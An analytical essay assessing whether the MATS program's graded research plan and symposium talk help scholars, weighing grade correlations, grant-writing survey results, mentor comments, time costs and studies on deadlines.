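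In the summer, scholars tended to lose the most points on the threat model and the theory of change, and did better on planned activities. In the winter, the median score for the theory of change was as high as the median for planned activities. The winter workshop on theories of change may have helped, but the graders may also have been more generous.

The rubrics for plans and talks reward different things, and different people applied them, so the gap between 76 and 86 doesn't show that scholars present better than they plan. MATS paid alumni to grade the plans, while anyone at the symposium could score a talk, including the speaker's friends. The average winter talk received 15 evaluations, and every talk received at least four. This limits the effect of any one generous friend, but doesn't correct for an audience that scores generously overall.

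### Plan grades and later success

If graders can recognise a good plan, scholars whose plans get high grades might also impress their mentors or publish more. *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?*, an unsigned 2026 analysis, tests this for three cohorts. It uses rank correlation, which is 1 if two measures put scholars in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated.

| Cohort | Plan grade and mentor's rating | Plan grade and number of publications |
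|---|---|---|
| Winter 2024-25 | 0.23 | 0.03 |
| Summer 2025 | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Winter 2026 | 0.06 | 0.04 |

Even the highest of these figures is weak. It comes from 72 scholars, so the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to 0.44, and the apparent decline across cohorts could be due to chance. The correlations with publications are effectively zero, although the analyst describes them as modest but generally positive. That result was almost inevitable for Winter 2026, because the analysis is dated six weeks after that cohort's symposium and few papers appear that fast.

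Mentors' ratings also don't distinguish well between a scholar's different strengths. They cover technical skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission. According to a companion analysis, *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?*, a single underlying factor accounts for 60% to 69% of the variation in these four ratings, depending on the cohort. The analyst interprets this as a halo effect, in which a mentor who thinks highly of a scholar rates that scholar highly on everything. Even if a grader correctly judges that a scholar's theory of change is unusually careful, the mentor's ratings might not reflect it.

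These correlations don't show whether writing the plan helps. Even if it saved every scholar one week of wasted work, the grades could still be unrelated to later outcomes. A scholar with a confused project might write a bad plan and benefit the most, because writing it exposed the confusion in July instead of August. The low correlations are a much better argument against using the grades to choose people for the extension or for spotlight talks than against assigning the plan.

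### Grant writing

The most favourable evidence concerns grants. At the start of the winter program, 69% of scholars felt unconfident or very unconfident about submitting a grant proposal. By the end, 82% felt confident or very confident, and proposal writing had become the least important of the career obstacles scholars reported. Of the 42 who applied to the LTFF for extension funding, 30 received it.

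Rocket and colleagues credit the redesigned plan, which MATS modelled on the LTFF's application, and the workshops on theories of change and grant applications. They add that the seven-week series of strategy discussions, on topics such as how hard alignment is, might have helped scholars write theories of change.

However, the previous cohort improved almost as much without the redesign. In Summer 2023, 70% of scholars began unconfident or very unconfident and 80% ended confident or very confident. Any effect of the redesign was too small to see in these figures. Both cohorts had to write a plan, which could still have helped them, but both also had a session with Thomas Larsen of the LTFF, and neither had a comparison group.

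Scholars could have become more confident for at least two other reasons. According to MATS, those who wanted the extension had to submit a grant application midway through the program. Writing a real application with money at stake is probably better practice than writing a plan that resembles one. Scholars also had a project by the end, often with some results and a mentor who would vouch for it. They were invited to consider the strength of a possible proposal when they rated their confidence in the survey, so their ratings could have risen even if they had learned nothing about writing.

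The LTFF's 71% acceptance rate has no baseline for comparison. MATS had accepted only 15% of its applicants that winter, so the fund was choosing from a group that MATS and its mentors had already screened. Isolating the effect of the research plan would require comparing these scholars with applicants who had similar experience and mentors but had never written a plan.

Over the winter program, funding became a larger obstacle for scholars even as grant writing became a smaller one. Scholars who apply for grants in future may also face different questions, because EA Funds is closing the LTFF, whose grant application was the original model for the research plan, and launching a Transformative AI Fund with a new team.

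### Self-rated research skills

Scholars rated their own skills out of ten at the beginning and end of the winter program. Two of these skills are close to those that scholars practise when writing the research plan. Their average rating for "research taste", roughly the ability to choose a direction and notice when to abandon it, rose by 1.35 points, and their rating for the ability to build a theory of change rose by 1.25. They reported larger gains in technical skill (1.53) and in their knowledge of other organisations' research (1.93).

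So scholars felt they had improved least at the skill the plan's graders focus on most. The same was true in Summer 2023, when MATS asked scholars only at the end how much they had improved. They rated their improvement 5.9 out of 10 for theories of change, about 7 for research direction and 7.2 for technical skill.

This is weak evidence against the plan, because self-ratings can fall for good reasons. Rocket and colleagues suggest that some scholars lowered their ratings of technical skill or knowledge because they had realised how little they understood before. The same could easily happen with theories of change. A scholar who discovers while writing the plan that no developer has a reason to use the proposed monitor would, if honest, give a lower rating, at least for a while.

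More encouragingly, scholars in Summer 2023 who attributed less of the program's value to their mentors tended to report more improvement in developing theories of change. MATS took this as a sign that Scholar Support and the parts of the program meant to encourage such thinking helped independently of mentorship. The research plan is a plausible cause, but scholars also talked to each other throughout the summer about which research mattered, which could have had the same effect.

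### Comments from scholars and mentors

In the winter survey, MATS asked scholars to rate mentorship, research management, seminars, workshops, the office, strategy discussions, networking and community health. The published results include no rating for the plan or the talk. MATS also asked scholars how many productive hours research management had gained them (the median was ten) and how large a grant they would have accepted instead (the median was $1,000). These are unusually good questions, and MATS could ask them about the plan too.

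The remaining evidence is a handful of comments, mostly about research managers, which suggest that the assignments at least prompted useful conversations. One scholar said that a research manager had encouraged them to think about the theory of change and motivation for their research, and had given feedback on grant applications. An experienced researcher who worked alone said they got little from research management apart from help with ideas for the plan.

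One mentor said that scholars sometimes brought "a sensible project plan for the rest of the program" to meetings and were very aware of MATS's deadlines. Another, who was short of time, was glad that the research manager had helped a scholar write "various reports". The research manager knew what structure MATS expected, so the mentor could concentrate on the content. This suggests that part of the work of writing these documents was finding out what MATS wanted. A third mentor complained that a research manager couldn't answer a scholar's questions about the extension application, so the mentor had to ask the people in charge of the decision.

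In *About my job*, a MATS research manager lists helping scholars prepare for the plan and the symposium as a regular duty, along with planning experiments and reviewing drafts. Scholars who benefit from the plan may therefore be benefiting mainly from the manager's help. MATS could drop the plan and keep the conversations with research managers, though scholars might then have less reason to start them.

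### Communication skills and research time

The case for the presentation depends heavily on its value as communication practice, which at least one winter mentor thought scholars needed. The mentor described one or two scholars as hidden talents who would be great researchers if not for problems such as poor communication. In a testimonial published by MATS, a former scholar says the program improved their science communication and introduced them to fundraising, but doesn't mention either assignment. MATS presumably publishes few testimonials from disappointed scholars, so this one may not be representative.

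The comments on the retrospective by Rocket and colleagues include a discussion of how much research time this practice is worth. One reader proposed that research managers gradually stop writing progress reports for mentors and help scholars write their own, arguing that communicating well with a mentor is one of the most important soft skills for a researcher.

A respondent from the MATS side agreed that the skill matters but called scholars "incredibly time crunched" during the ten weeks. If research managers write the reports, scholars have more time for research. The respondent suggested a workshop late in the program, or practice during the extension. Someone who had written such reports for Ethan Perez mentioned the less time-consuming compromise of having scholars edit the reports before they went out.

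The exchange was about weekly reports, but the argument applies equally to the milestones. For those, MATS made the opposite choice and required every scholar to write a plan and present, however short of time they were. One difference is that a mentor already knows the project and can ask about anything unclear, while a stranger at the symposium has only a few minutes. Scholars may get less practice at explaining their work to strangers if nobody requires it.

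### Neglect and time costs

Some people in the program didn't think the plan was worth the time. In Summer 2023, some scholars neglected it because it wouldn't affect their extension or funding, and some mentors encouraged their scholars to put research first. The average grade of 74 therefore partly measures effort. The neglect also suggests that these scholars saw the plan mainly as an application form, since they would have had a reason to write it carefully anyway if they had expected it to improve their projects.

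The mentors' advice is harder to dismiss because they knew the projects well. But mentors and scholars have different incentives, since the mentor loses a day of work on the project, while much of the benefit, such as an easier grant application, may go to the scholar after the program.

*MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (2024), which covers 72 alumni of the first four programs, includes the same complaint. Asked whether MATS had harmed any of their career outcomes, one alum replied that the research proposal and the five-minute talk "took quite a bit of time away from research". Many of the others answered no.

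By MATS's own estimates, the plan and the talk together take each scholar a modest 8 to 12 hours, or 2% to 3% of a 400-hour research phase. For a cohort of 63 scholars, the total is 504 to 756 hours, equivalent to between one and two full research phases.

A scholar who drops a doomed experiment a week early because of the assignments saves about 40 hours, as much time as three to five people spend on the assignments. Nobody has counted how often this happens, but if it happened to only one scholar in four, the assignments would save roughly as much time as they take, even if they didn't improve grant writing or communication.

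The estimates also leave out some of the time scholars spend. MATS expected some scholars to take significantly longer on both assignments. It asked the 2023 cohort to be at the office for at least five hours on the day of the symposium, and the winter symposium took two days. A scholar who attended the whole winter symposium probably spent more time listening than the three to four hours MATS estimated for preparing a talk. Scholars can learn a lot from other people's talks, but they can't spend that time on experiments.

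Scholars may also find it harder to spare an hour near the end of the program than at the beginning. One winter scholar said that as "deadlines loomed" it became much harder to give up half a day for a strategy discussion. Preparing a talk in the final week takes time away from producing the results the talk is supposed to present.

*MATS 9 Retrospective and Advice*, by a Winter 2026 participant, makes the related argument that for someone without a strong CV, working on the project to earn a good reference from the mentor is far more valuable than applying for jobs during the program. By similar reasoning, a scholar whose research plan was adequate after one day might do better to work on the project than to spend a third day polishing the plan.

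### Evidence from after the program

Scholars in the spring 2024 extension had few requirements, and some missed them. MATS surveyed 16 scholars near the end of the extension and 18 about five months later. Most appreciated the greater freedom and fewer commitments than in the main program, but some felt isolated. Suggested improvements included soft deadlines or milestones aligned with conference deadlines, which MATS said it was considering. MATS also observed that scholars tend to focus on hands-on tasks and that many would benefit from setting milestones.

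Alumni of that extension advised future scholars to begin with a clearly structured schedule and plan, and to use what MATS had taught about writing research proposals. This is about the closest the published feedback comes to endorsing the Research Plan. These alumni had all chosen to continue their research and won a place in the extension, so they were probably more favourable to MATS than the average scholar. The soft deadline they wanted, for a paper the scholar already intends to write, is also much less demanding than a graded document with a section on neglectedness.

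Longer follow-up would help because, as MATS explained in a comment on *MATS Summer 2023 Postmortem*, a scholar's impact is difficult to judge until 3 to 12 months after the program. But MATS also thought it plausible that the top one to five scholars account for most of a cohort's impact. If so, an average over 60 scholars could easily miss the most important benefit, such as a plan that led one exceptional scholar to a better project. Alumni surveys are also likely to be too favorable. According to the 2026 overview of MATS selection data, the 2025 alumni survey was voluntary and skews towards engaged and successful alumni.

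### Experiments on deadlines

Controlled studies of deadlines outside MATS have had mixed results. Ariely and Wertenbroch (2002), in *Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance*, found that students with evenly spaced deadlines for three papers got better grades than students who chose their own dates. In a second experiment, proofreaders with evenly spaced deadlines caught more errors than those who set their own, who in turn did better than those with a single deadline at the end. Bisin and Hyndman (2020), in *Present-Bias, Procrastination and Deadlines in a Field Experiment*, found that students wanted to set themselves deadlines, but that the deadlines didn't seem to make them more likely to finish. It isn't obvious how much of this transfers to MATS. Research doesn't divide neatly into equal parts the way proofreading does. The experiments also set deadlines for the work itself, whereas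 a scholar can submit a research plan on time without having made any progress on the research. The symposium is closer to the experiments because scholars need something to show, but it comes at the end, when it is too late to spread the work out. Scholars also meet their mentors and research managers every week, so an extra deadline probably helps them less than it would help a student working alone.
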